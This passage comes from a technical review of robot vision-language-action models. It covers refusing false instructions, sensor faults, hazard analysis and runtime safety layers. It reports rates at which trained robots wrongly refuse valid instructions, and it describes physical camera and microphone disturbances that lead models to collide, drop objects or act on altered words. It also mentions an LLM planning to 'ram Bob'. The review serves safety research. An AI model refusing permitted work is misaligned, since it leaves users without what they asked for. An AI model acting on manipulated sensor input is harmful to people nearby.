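Refusal training looks as good as SAFI when the model controls the robot from the start of the task. But when the model with refusal training took over partway through the stove task, it turned on the stove in nearly every run. When it took over halfway through the bottle task, it never put the bottle on the rack, but 65% of those runs ended in an incident. A test that checks only whether the robot completed the forbidden task would count a dropped bottle as a success.

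The training recordings have to cover the whole task. Liu and colleagues trained a version of SAFI only on recordings from before the gripper closed. It refused from the start, but after takeover it completed the withheld task in 100.0% of runs in the Spatial suite and 98.7% in the Object suite. When they spread the same number of examples over the whole task, both figures fell to 0.6%. With the other methods in this section too, a model that rejects a false instruction before moving may still carry on if the evidence arrives later.

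SAFI wasn't perfect in the other suites. On one bowl task, the robot still completed the withheld action in 27.5% of the halfway takeovers. Its grip on that bowl also became less reliable in a test twice as long. The gripper was touching the bowl in 72.5% of cases at the normal end of the run, but in only 32.5% at the end of the longer run. All the experiments were in simulation, with one model and one training seed.

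Liu and colleagues also chose only tasks for which holding still was safe, so they didn't test cases where stopping is dangerous. Even where holding still was right, a simple scripted command held the object slightly steadier than SAFI did, and a separate safety layer could send that command. Training would add more if it taught the model when to stop, but SAFI's prohibition is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on what the robot sees.

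### Missed conflicts and wrongful refusals

The rate at which a model detects false instructions means little without the rate at which it wrongly refuses valid ones. None of these studies reports wrongful refusals separately, but their rate can't be higher than the reported failure rate on valid tasks, because a robot that refuses a task also fails it.

| Method | False or withheld instructions it acted on | Highest possible rate of wrongful refusals |
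|---|---|---|
| Training to stand still | 100% (absent objects) | 5.0–8.5% |
| Instruct-Verify-and-Act | 0% (plausible), 4.4% (absurd) | 57.3% |
| RationalVLA | No figure | 4.3% (first task, familiar wording) |
| ROAM | Only a combined figure: 34–36% of decisions wrong once in the room | No separate figure |
| SAFI | 1.3% (withheld tasks, after takeover) | 3.1–6.9% |

In Instruct-Verify-and-Act, the upper limit on how often the robot could have refused valid instructions is high because it failed most valid tasks. Most of those failures were probably due to clumsiness rather than refusal. The robot succeeded 92% of the time on the block-sliding task, so it can't have refused more than 8% of valid instructions there. It never succeeded on the jar task, so the limit there is 100%.

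*Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), a study of image editing, is an example of full reporting. Before training on paired feasible and infeasible requests, its model refused 0.4% of the infeasible ones. Afterward, it refused 93.0% of the infeasible requests and 0.8% of the feasible ones. A control trained on only the feasible examples did not learn to refuse.

Even a 0.8% rate of refusing valid instructions can be noticeable. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 instructions given to a household robot are false. At those two rates, the robot would correctly refuse about 19 of them and wrongly refuse about 8 of the 980 valid ones, so nearly a third of its refusals would be mistakes. If it refused a fifth of valid instructions, it would make 196 such mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a missed conflict is compared with a needless refusal.

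The mix of training examples affects this balance. Defective instructions came from a dataset that made up 30% of RationalVLA's training mix, while in a home they might be 2%. If a model has learned to expect 30%, an instruction that it rates as 50% likely to be defective would really have odds of

(0.02 / 0.98) / (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 0.048

which is a probability of about 4.5%. Developers can correct for this by raising the threshold for refusal, provided that the model outputs a usable probability and they know roughly how often people give false instructions. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that their own mix is artificial too.

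Recalibration doesn't help with kinds of conflict that were missing from the training data. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), a general vision-language model trained to reject false claims about valid images did not learn to decline a valid question about an invalid image. According to the same study, a model trained on a small set of refusal templates can learn to recognise the templates. Two of the study's trained variants also declined a fifth of the valid images.

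RAMA's 159 test instructions were new to RationalVLA, but they came from the same word-swapping program and language model as the training set. A harder test would have people write the false instructions without seeing the training examples, and include kinds of conflict that the training left out. None of the training sets described here includes a false premise that only a force sensor could reveal, such as that a full kettle is empty. There is therefore no evidence yet that a model trained to reject instructions with missing objects or absurd requests would also reject this kind.

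## What happens when the sensor is the one at fault?

A faulty sensor can make a correct instruction look false. If somebody's hand covers the camera, a robot told to fetch the white bowl won't see it. If its wrist sensor has drifted upwards by 1.5 kilograms, an empty kettle will seem full. A robot that always trusted its sensors would refuse correct instructions in both cases, and so might one trained to reject false instructions.

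If people seldom make mistakes, the sensor may cause most apparent conflicts. Suppose that 2% of requests name an object that isn't there, and that the camera misses 5% of the objects that are. In 1,000 requests, the robot would correctly find 20 objects missing and would fail to detect 49 that are present. The speaker would be right in 49 of these 69 apparent conflicts, or 71%.

### Black and frozen pictures

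In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 and GR00T on three LIBERO suites while one of the robot's two cameras sent either a black image or the same old image repeatedly. With the camera overlooking the scene blacked out, π0.5 completed 28.9% of its runs and GR00T 51.6%. With the wrist camera blacked out, they completed 13.1% and 12.2%. Frozen images were worse, and neither model completed more than 9.3% of its runs with either camera frozen.

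When the wrist camera froze, the arm moved almost normally for the first second, but within a few seconds its movements no longer resembled the normal ones. In the Spatial suite, π0.5 displaced some other object by more than two centimetres in 42.7% of runs with a frozen wrist camera, compared with 5.3% when the picture was black. A frozen picture is also harder to detect, because a program can recognise a black picture from its brightness but has to compare a frozen one with earlier pictures or with the arm's movement.

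Other sensors made up for some of the loss. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of runs if it received the gripper's position, and in 28.7% if it didn't.

### Evidence-Gated Regularization

Yang, Romeres and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing Which Modality Matters*, describe two ways in which a policy can depend on the wrong sensors:

- **Nuisance sensitivity.** Disturbing a sensor that is irrelevant at that moment changes the robot's movement. A robot crossing a room needs only its head camera, but an unfamiliar object on the floor, visible only to its wrist cameras, can make it stop.
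- **Single-modality insufficiency.** The policy fails when one useful sensor is left, although that sensor would be enough. A robot reaching into a shelf may stop when a board blocks its head camera, even though its wrist camera still shows the target.

They blame small and uniform sets of demonstrations, in which the same views always occur together. Their remedy, Evidence-Gated Regularization (EGR), starts by giving each sensor an evidence score between 0 and 1 at every moment of every demonstration. For a camera, a program measures the share of the image filled by the object to be handled. If that object is visible, the program adds 0.3 times the share filled by the destination. It then divides each camera's total by the highest total.

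Suppose a robot is putting a can in a bin. The can fills 4% of the head camera's picture and the bin 10%, so its total is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.07. The right wrist camera shows only the can, at 2%, for a total of 0.02. The left wrist camera shows only the bin, which doesn't count without the can. The evidence scores are 1 for the head camera, 0.29 for the right wrist and 0 for the left.

For touch, the score is usually 1 during contact and 0 otherwise. If contact is continuous, the score is the reading's similarity to a reference pattern, such as the feel of a crack.

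Training then adds two losses, which compare the movements that the policy predicts from intact and corrupted inputs:

invariance loss = w₁ × (movement from all sensors − movement with this sensor corrupted)²

sufficiency loss = w₂ × (movement from all sensors − movement with only this sensor intact)²

The weights depend on the evidence score E:

w₁ = max(0, (0.2 − E) / 0.2)

w₂ = max(0, (E − 0.5) / 0.5)

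In the example, the left wrist camera gets the full invariance weight, so the policy learns to move the same way even when that camera's image is corrupted. The head camera gets the full sufficiency weight, so the policy learns to act from that camera alone. The right wrist camera falls between the two thresholds and gets neither weight. Yang and colleagues corrupt the images by covering random patches with noise, and add the two losses to the usual training loss with factors of 0.2 and 0.1. When no camera shows the object, a gate switches both losses off. The method adds no computation once the robot is running.

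The table compares EGR with ordinary π0.5. The simulated results come from 36 short manipulation tasks in BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of household activities, each run 20 times. The real-world results come from 40 attempts per condition by a robot with two arms and three cameras. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Condition | Simulation, π0.5 | Simulation, EGR | Real robot, π0.5 | Real robot, EGR |
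|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cameras intact | 12.5 | 16.4 | 70 | 80 |
| Irrelevant camera corrupted | 9.4 | 16.5 | 52.5 | 90 |
| Only one useful camera intact | 2.8 | 6.1 | 25 | 72.5 |
| Unfamiliar object in view | not tested | not tested | 30 | 85 |

Yang and colleagues report relative gains of 75% and 120% under corruption in simulation, which is correct but flattering. The improved robot still failed five times out of six with an irrelevant camera corrupted, and 94% of the time with only one useful camera left. Ordinary π0.5's success rate of 2.8% has a standard error across the 36 tasks that is also 2.8 points, which is possible only if the robot completed one task every time and the other 35 never.

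EGR removed the effect of the irrelevant camera, since its success rate was the same with and without the corruption. Its remaining failures came from the difficulty of the tasks. Randomly dropping sensors during training, a simpler and older remedy, did not improve performance in any of the three simulated conditions.

The real robot's results are much more encouraging, and the gains under all three kinds of disturbance are too large to be chance. A second real robot, with one camera and two touch sensors, improved from 8 to 18 successes in 20 when only the useful touch sensor was intact. With an unfamiliar object in view, it improved from 11 to 14, which could be chance.

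The simulated test also favours the method somewhat. Yang and colleagues used the evidence score both to train the policy and to decide which cameras counted as irrelevant in the test, and only 47 of 118 candidate tasks passed their filters (36 manipulation and 11 navigation).

A larger worry is that a camera the task doesn't need can still matter for safety. The left wrist camera, which doesn't show the can, might be the only one that shows a child's hand. A policy that has learned to ignore that camera could also ignore the hand, so a separate system would have to watch for people.

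### TacVLA's contact rule

In *TacVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use an explicit rule to decide when the network receives touch readings. They added a touch pad with 120 pressure points to one finger of a robot running π0.5. If more than a set number of points exceed a pressure threshold, the program treats this as contact and passes the readings to the network. Otherwise, it sets them to zero and stops the rest of the network from using them.

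On four disassembly tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 63.75% of 80 attempts without touch, 71.25% with touch always on and 83.75% with the contact rule. For picking an object out of a dark box, the corresponding figures were 2, 8 and 14 out of 20. These samples are too small to firmly separate the rule's contribution from luck. The evidence for the rule is stronger when the front camera is blocked. In that condition, TacVLA succeeded in 62.5% of disassembly attempts, compared with 30% for π0.5 without touch, and removing the rule lowered the success rate by about 25 percentage points.

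TacVLA's rule is far easier to inspect than EGR. An engineer can press on the pad, see when the program registers contact, and log that decision at every step of a run. EGR's scores exist only during training, and their influence is then spread across the network's weights, so an engineer can only corrupt a sensor and see what the robot does. But TacVLA's rule covers only touch, and it either lets all the touch readings through or blocks them all. How the network uses the readings that get through is still just as hard to inspect.

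The rule also has no check on the touch pad. A dead pad looks the same as no contact, and a pad that has drifted upwards looks like permanent contact. *FORTH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with a slip detector whose threshold comes from readings taken during normal operation. In simulation, the detector raised no false alarms before the fault. On recordings from real sensors, where each sensor has its own offset, its false-alarm rate was 2.4% to 3.1%.

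### Deliberate disturbance

Some sensor errors are deliberate. In *Phantom Menace* (AAAI 2026), Lu, Chen and colleagues measured how four VLAs respond when an attacker physically disturbs their cameras or microphone. In simulation, the two most damaging camera disturbances at full strength reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero in all four LIBERO suites. Under the same disturbances, π0 completed between 24% and 83% of its runs, depending on the suite.

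The models did much worse on the real arm than in simulation. Together, the four models succeeded in 33 of 40 attempts without disturbance, but in only 12 of 240 across six kinds of camera disturbance. π0 accounted for 11 of those 12. The arm dropped objects, collided with things, picked up the wrong object or moved erratically. π0-FAST's success rate never fell below 36% in simulation, yet it failed all 60 of its disturbed attempts on the real arm, although Lu and colleagues describe the real and simulated results as strongly aligned. A model that withstands these disturbances in simulation may therefore fail under them on a real robot.

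The microphone results complicate the idea of an instruction contradicting a sensor, because a spoken instruction also arrives through a sensor. When the disturbance changed the words that reached the model, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 7% in one suite and zero in the other three, while π0 still completed 57% to 92% of tasks. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenVLA-OFT's closer attention to instructions. Several remedies for the vision shortcut train a robot to follow language more faithfully, so they can also make it more vulnerable when the words it receives differ from what the speaker said.

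Their defence was to include disturbed pictures in 30% of the training data. This lowered OpenVLA's success on undisturbed tasks by about three points, and the other models' by less. Under medium-strength disturbance, OpenVLA's success rose in nearly every case, with the largest gain from 0% to 66.6%. Against one kind of disturbance, however, its success was no higher than 36% in any suite. The test used the same six kinds of camera disturbance as the training, so it doesn't show how well the models would perform under a new kind. The defence also didn't cover the microphone.

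### Does the robot know that a sensor has failed?

EGR and Lu and colleagues' defence provide robustness by making the robot's movement less sensitive to a sensor fault, but neither produces a signal that a sensor is faulty. Conventional fault detection raises an alarm and often identifies the faulty sensor. TacVLA's rule does produce a signal, but it indicates contact, not whether the pad is working.

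*End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) found a VLA less sensitive to sensor disturbances than a conventional modular system doing the same job. Such robustness is useful, but without an alarm it can hide a fault until the next one occurs. Suppose a robot has two cameras but needs only one, and each fails on average once in 1,000 hours. If an alarm brings a repair within an hour of one camera failing, the chance that the other fails in the meantime is 0.1%. If the robot keeps working and nobody notices the fault for 100 hours, the chance is nearly 10%.

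Continuing the task after a sensor fails can also be the wrong response. Suh and colleagues replaced a black picture's features with the average features of many normal pictures. With the scene camera black, π0.5's success rate rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of runs in which it displaced another object also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. The researchers suggest that the model may have treated the average as a real view of the scene.

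Several other systems come closer to fault detection. In *RAPID*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest, which tells the policy which sensors are plugged in. They point out that methods for coping with missing sensors typically assume that something else has already detected the malfunction. Their signal identifies a disconnected sensor, but not one that is connected but giving wrong readings.

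In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) describe a program that uses a single camera image and the instruction to identify problems such as fog, blur or poor light, and to estimate how much removing each one would reduce the risk of failure. In simulation, it correctly identified which problems were present over 99% of the time. On a real arm, it estimated that correcting near-darkness would cut the failure rate by 96 percentage points and that removing a stray object would cut it by 3. The measured reductions were 96 and 4 points. A robot with this information could answer "it's too dark to see" instead of "there is no white bowl". However, the program handles only the kinds of problem labelled in its training data.

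The best example for body sensors is a monitor for a walking robot, which Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*. It learns how each sensor normally influences the robot's gait and looks for influences that don't fit. Given that a fault existed, it identified the right sensor for 27 of 37 simulated faults, including offsets, drift and stuck readings. When it also had to detect the fault, it raised an alarm in 454 of 640 faulty runs and in none of 64 healthy ones. Repairing the suspect reading raised the number of successful walks from 259 to 382. Ziegler and colleagues haven't tested the monitor on a VLA, and it relies on the regular rhythm of walking, which tasks like putting away dishes lack.

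Predicting that a task will fail is different from detecting a faulty sensor. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *VLA-FAIL* (2026) both use a VLA's internal activity to predict that a run is going wrong. That is a good reason to stop, but a frozen camera and a false instruction could set off the same alarm. The robot should report a fault if the camera is frozen and question the speaker if the instruction is false. *ActFovea* (2026) checks whether successive pictures fit the robot's movements, and it brought every run with a frozen picture to a timely safe stop. None of these tests combined a faulty sensor with a false instruction.

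The robot can detect the drifting wrist sensor with a simpler check. Before the robot grasps the kettle, its gripper is empty, so the load reading should be zero. If the reading is already 1.5 kilograms, the sensor has drifted and the kettle may well be empty, as the speaker said. This check is quick and needs no second sensor, but it would miss a cable that snags only once the robot lifts the kettle.

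## What does hazard analysis reveal about these conflicts?

Checking that an empty gripper reads zero catches a drifted wrist sensor, but only if someone thinks of the check before the robot goes into use. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Many older methods start from a part that breaks and work out the consequences. These methods suit a drifting sensor but not a kettle that someone has refilled, because every part of the robot may be working properly when the kettle is refilled.

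System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from the commands that a controller gives. *RL-STPA* (2026) lists five steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which hazardous states could lead to them.
2. Draw the control loop, showing who commands what and what information comes back.
3. For each command, look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
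4. Work out what could cause the controller to give that command anyway.
5. Write a requirement that prevents it.

STPA considers the worst case, so it doesn't need the missing figure for how often people give robots false premises.

### The kettle robot's commands

Suppose the shelf can hold 2 kilograms, and the kettle weighs 1 kilogram empty and 2.5 full. The losses to prevent are an injury and a broken shelf or kettle. In the control loop, a person instructs the model, the model commands the arm, and the cameras and wrist sensor provide feedback. The model has some internal estimate of the kettle's weight, and the word "empty" and the force reading conflict over what that estimate should be. An engineer can look up the estimate in a conventional program but has to infer a VLA's estimate from how the arm moves, which is one reason *RL-STPA* reinterprets STPA's steps for learned policies.

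STPA considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The examples are illustrative.

| Command | Not given | Given when it shouldn't be | Too early or too late | Too long or too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | The kettle boils dry on a hot stove | The grip is too weak for a full kettle | Someone is still pouring water in | The arm stops before the kettle clears the edge of the sink |
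| Carry | The arm keeps holding hot water above someone's hands | The full kettle goes to the weak shelf | The arm sets off before the force reading settles | The arm keeps going after the reading shows 2.5 kg |
| Ask | The robot ignores the heavy reading | The robot asks someone who hasn't looked, and trusts the answer | The question comes after the kettle is on the shelf | The robot waits so long that its grip weakens |
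| Stop | The arm continues towards a person | The arm stops with hot water above a person | The arm stops after hitting someone | The arm restarts before the person has moved away |

The hazard analysis has as many unsafe entries for asking and stopping as for lifting and carrying. A robot that became more cautious overall would therefore avoid some of these hazards but cause others.

### Four causes of the same unsafe command

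At least four causes can make the robot carry the full kettle to the weak shelf. Each leads to a different requirement, and an engineer can test all four without knowing how the model works inside.

| Cause | What happens | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | Someone refilled the kettle after the speaker last looked | The arm must not bring more than 2 kg within 20 cm of the shelf, whatever the instruction says | Fill the kettle to different levels and call it empty in different words |
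| Faulty sensor | The wrist sensor has drifted down by 1.5 kg, so a full kettle reads 1 kg | The arm must not lift anything unless the empty gripper reads within 0.1 kg of zero | Add known errors to the reading, in both directions |
| Misread instruction | There are two kettles, and the speaker meant the other one | If two objects fit the noun, the robot must weigh both or ask before carrying either to the shelf | Set out a full and an empty kettle and swap their positions at random |
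| Correct detection without a halt | The software flags the weight, but the arm finishes the movement it had planned | The arm must come to rest within 0.2 seconds of the flag | Trigger the flag at random moments and time the arm |

The requirements depend on one another. A sensor that passes the zero check may still read 0.1 kilograms low, so the weight limit has to take effect at 1.9 kilograms instead of 2 kilograms. In the third case, the weight limit would also keep the wrong kettle off the shelf, but the robot would then tell the speaker that the kettle is full while the empty one stands beside it.

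The fourth cause is easy to overlook because a test of the detector alone would show no fault. If a model plans one second of movement at a time and the arm moves at 30 centimetres a second, an arm that finishes its current plan can travel 30 centimetres after the detector flags a conflict. If it instead brakes steadily to a stop over 0.2 seconds, it travels 3 centimetres. *SayDo* reported a similar failure.

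*When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (Khalastchi, 2026) proposes TRACE, a quick method for reviewing one command, based on three years of work with social robots. The reviewer keeps the request fixed, changes one premise and follows the change through the system to the last point where something could still stop the action. This separates evidence the robot never gathered from evidence it had but didn't use. An office robot called Alice once drove down a freshly mopped corridor because it had no way to detect a wet floor. In another group's published design, a robot delivers a medication reminder after a detour, by which time the person may have taken the medicine. The software included an action for asking a question, but the published plan didn't use it.

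In the kettle example, π0 without force readings has the first problem and needs a sensor. A robot that records the force but never passes it to the planner has the second problem and needs a connection from the sensor to the planner. TRACE also includes a check for whether the remedy would cause the opposite error, such as a rule against carrying any full kettle that stops the robot from making tea.

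STPA has produced similar findings for MammoBot, a two-armed prototype robot that holds patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Staff can't hold patients themselves because of the radiation. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the system's state, rather than from broken parts. For example, the robot may assume that the patient is motionless while the radiographer confirms too early.

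Stefanakos and colleagues require the system to recheck the patient's posture, the planned path and the patient's readiness after any interruption or unexpected movement. No part of the software may bypass a request to stop, and no single action by a user may start a movement or an X-ray. A kettle robot could apply the first requirement by weighing the kettle again whenever someone has touched it. Because they worked from a model of the procedure and expert judgement, Stefanakos and colleagues treat the requirements as still needing to be tested, not as a guarantee.

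### Rating hazards, and RAISE

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the car industry's method, ranks the hazards it finds, which STPA does not. It combines each malfunction with a situation in which it could occur and rates the result for severity (how bad the injury would be), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily the people involved could avoid the harm). The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 rates severity and controllability from 1 to 3 and exposure from 1 to 4, with higher numbers being worse. The worst combination receives level D, and each step down on any scale lowers the level by one, through C, B and A.

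The kettle falling from the shelf might rate 2 for severity, 4 for exposure if people stand below the shelf every day, and 3 for controllability because nobody could dodge it. These ratings are one step below the worst combination, so the hazard is level C. Moving the shelf to a spot where people rarely stand might reduce exposure to 2 and lower the hazard to level A. Exposure doesn't include how often the robot malfunctions. But if the malfunction is a failure to reject a false instruction, false instructions are part of the situation, and an engineer needs to know how common they are.

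Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, extend hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) to cover spoken and written instructions. They apply their method, RAISE, to SimLingo, a model that drives a simulated car from camera images and can take instructions in ordinary language. They list five functions, including processing the camera image and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as being at an intersection, changing lanes and reversing, which gives at least 45 combinations. They also add "Safe Events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a safe instruction.

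The results feed into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. RAISE provides two reusable templates, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Each template divides its claim by driving situation and keeps dividing until a piece of evidence can support each part. Having both is a strength because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first template but fail the second.

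However, RAISE gives Safe Events no risk rating, so it misses the danger of rejecting a safe instruction. Suppose a passenger shouts "brake!" because a child whom the camera has missed is running into the road. The instruction is safe, and rejecting it could kill the child. STPA would list this under commands not given, but RAISE rates only what happens when a function fails on the hazardous side. Yu and colleagues instead justify accepting safe instructions on the grounds that the car would otherwise collect too many penalty points on its way to the destination.

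A robot can also delay acting on an instruction instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. For example, a lane change may be dangerous now but harmless in five seconds. In *SafeDriveVLA*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a driving model to choose between following an instruction at once, following it cautiously and overriding it. The cautious option covers the case where the car should wait for a gap.

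### The evidence for SimLingo

The top claim in the safety case is that SimLingo is safe enough to use in the CARLA driving simulator. The published results give this claim little support. In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the model to reject unsafe instructions, but they don't report how often it does so. Their main test of instruction-following uses a flag set so that the model is meant to obey even dangerous instructions, such as driving into an object. SimLingo scored about 73% on this test, in which a planned collision could count as a success. The test was also open-loop, meaning the model predicted a path but the car didn't drive it.

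In closed-loop tests, where the model's outputs move the car and change what its sensors pick up next, SimLingo finished 67% of short, deliberately difficult routes without an infraction. The other third of the runs had an infraction or did not finish, even though no dangerous instruction was involved.

Later tests by other groups were even less favourable. Xie and colleagues removed all traffic, turned every light green and asked SimLingo to change lanes. It completed none of the lane changes, although its open-loop rate had been 83%. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave driving models two different instructions in the same scene, both of them safe and possible. SimLingo completed 7.81% of single requests and both requests in 1.04% of pairs. In about 87% of its successes, it failed the other instruction in the pair, as one would expect if the car mostly did what it would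 have done without instructions.

These failures weaken both halves of the safety case. A car that doesn't change lanes when asked will also not change lanes when doing so is dangerous, so it would appear to follow the safety rules without having assessed the danger. Xie and colleagues therefore test following safe instructions and refusing unsafe ones together. On 150 routes where an unsafe instruction arrived at a critical moment, the best version of SimLingo had 60 collisions, compared with 38 for their own model. Some of the 60 may be ordinary driving errors, since SimLingo often fails without such instructions.

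Better results in the simulator would still leave some questions unanswered. Renz and colleagues decided which of SimLingo's training instructions were safe by replaying the other vehicles along recorded paths, so those vehicles didn't react to the car. A real driver might brake and prevent a collision, or speed up and cause one. Researchers also can't use a simulator to find out what passengers will ask for or how often, which the exposure rating depends on. Yu and colleagues leave inconsistencies in perception to future work, so their templates cover a dangerous instruction but not a camera fault that makes a dangerous instruction look safe.

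### When an ordinary request becomes dangerous

The instruction "close the drawer" becomes dangerous when a child's fingers are in the drawer, so a hazard analysis can't classify instructions as safe or dangerous without also describing the scene. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this problem, with 51 household scenarios covering seven kinds of hazard. Each dangerous scenario has safe twins that require nearly the same movement. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a stove in one dangerous scenario and on a tray in a safe twin.

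Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on demonstrations of safe tasks only and tested them on ten sets of twins. They recorded whether the arm approached the relevant object, whether it reached a point where harm was about to happen, and whether it finished the task. The second measure distinguishes a robot that refuses to hand a knife to a baby from one that tries but drops the knife just before the handover. As training improved the models' success on the safe tasks, their success on the dangerous ones also rose.

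The table gives average results, in percent, for two of the models. For the rows marked "refusals added", half of the training examples showed the arm starting a dangerous task and then withdrawing.

| Model and training | Safe task finished | Dangerous task finished | Dangerous task reached the critical point |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, safe tasks only | 25 | 22 | 44 |
| VLA-Adapter, refusals added | 26 | 1 | 3 |
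| π0, safe tasks only | 36 | 33 | 61 |
| π0, refusals added | 36 | 4 | 6 |
| π0 on a real arm, safe tasks only | 46.0 | 39.6 | no figure |
| π0 on a real arm, refusals added | 47.4 | 0.4 | no figure |

With safe training only, π0 was almost as likely to finish the dangerous task as the safe one. On the real arm, it completed the dangerous handover to a soft mannequin representing a baby in 82% of trials. Ranking models by completion rate alone can also give the wrong order. When the task was to push something into a power socket, NORA finished less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but reached the critical point more often (62% against 46%).

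The added refusals worked very well, but they came from the same scenario templates as the tests. Most of the remaining failures in simulation involved twin scenarios that look or sound alike, such as handing something to a baby.

In HazardArena, the dangerous version of a task usually names a different object or destination from the safe version, so the benchmark doesn't quite show the same sentence changing from harmless to dangerous. Chen and colleagues also had a vision-language model judge each task, and the instruction was usually enough for it to identify the dangerous ones. Given only the text, the model flagged 92% of the dangerous tasks, but also 25% of the safe ones. Given the picture as well, it flagged 83% of the dangerous tasks and 14% of the safe ones.

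Xie and colleagues come closer with their driving routes, because they chose instructions that would be safe in another scene. *GuardianBench* (2026) instead keeps the picture fixed and changes the instruction, in 1,512 pairs. The 16 models tested often gave both instructions the same verdict, which suggests they judged the scene without relating the instruction to it.

### Can the list of hazards ever be complete?

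HARA requires a list of situations, but open-ended language creates too many to list. A household robot that knows 10 verbs, 50 objects, 10 adjectives and 20 places could receive 100,000 different instructions of one simple form, and each could be safe in one scene and dangerous in another. Tests cover very few of these combinations. The driving system in *Jev with Foresight* (2026) blocked all 23 unsafe requests in a set of 138 commands. Even if future unsafe requests resembled those 23, that result would only justify 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than about 12% of them. Another option is to analyse each instruction when it arrives. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a language model fills in a 12-part hazard table before the robot plans, though the model can miss hazards too.

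The best reply is that people can say anything, but the robot can only do a limited number of things. The kettle robot has four commands and each can be unsafe in four ways, so the analysis has 16 entries however the speaker phrases the request. RAISE's nine situations are mostly manoeuvres, and a car doesn't have many more. Alice's designers limited the robot to a fixed set of approved actions. A language model translated what people said into one of these actions, and the robot could decline a request that fitted none of them. Khalastchi notes the drawback that engineers had to write every action by hand and the robot could do little else.

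The reply is right about the commands, but listing commands doesn't identify the circumstances that make them unsafe. When Khalastchi's group asked ChatGPT for a plan to "ram Bob", it produced a plausible sequence of approaching and driving, both of which a robot needs to do every day. VLAs also output small movements instead of commands such as "carry", so an analyst has to decide which stretches of movement count as carrying.

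Limits on physical quantities avoid part of this difficulty. A rule against bringing more than 2 kilograms near the shelf applies whatever the wording, plan or kind of model, and so do limits on speed, force and distance from a person. These limits don't prevent hazards that depend on what an object is, such as dropping a wallet in the bin, which takes the same movement as dropping in a used tissue. The vision-language judge in HazardArena detected none of the cases in which a robot was about to damage or throw away someone's property.

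## Can a separate safety layer overrule the model?

A rule against bringing more than 2 kilograms near the shelf protects people only if something enforces it when the model's plan violates the rule. Runtime assurance is a standard design for this. An unverified controller operates the robot, while a simpler, verified system monitors the controller and can take over.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the unverified controller was a student pilot. The pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its collision-avoidance system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

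A common software safety layer is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies to deep learning. It has a high-performance controller without guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In a robot arm, these could be a VLA, a program that brakes the arm, and code that compares distances and loads with fixed limits. The monitor doesn't depend on how the VLA works, so developers can retrain or replace it without repeating the safety argument. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats runtime checks as a complement to testing and verification.

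The monitor has to act before the robot reaches a limit, because by then it may be too late to stop. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, for example, cannot brake in time. If a machine can slow down at a rate b, its speed at a distance d from an obstacle must not exceed √(2bd). An arm that brakes at 2.5 m/s² and is 20 centimetres from an obstacle can move towards it at no more than 1 metre a second. The safe controller also needs a safe state to end in, which for an ordinary aeroplane means circling.

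### Limits on distance and speed

A control barrier function turns a limit like this into a rule for every movement command. The designer chooses a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit, and requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

This lets h fall quickly while it is large but more and more slowly as it nears zero, so it never becomes negative. Suppose an arm must stay at least 0.25 metres from a person who is standing still. If d is the distance and v is the arm's speed towards the person, then h = d − 0.25, its rate of change is −v, and the rule becomes

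v ≤ α · (d − 0.25)

With α = 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 2 metres a second from 1.25 metres away and up to 0.5 metres a second from half a metre, but may not approach at all from 0.25 metres. If the model commands 1 metre a second from half a metre away, the filter reduces this to 0.5, the allowed speed closest to the command. If the person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres a second at that same distance, the arm has to back away at 1.1.

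A filter like this adjusts the model's command, while a Simplex monitor replaces it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that filters can chatter, making rapid back-and-forth corrections, and that Simplex can give the main controller only as much freedom as engineers have proved the backup can handle.

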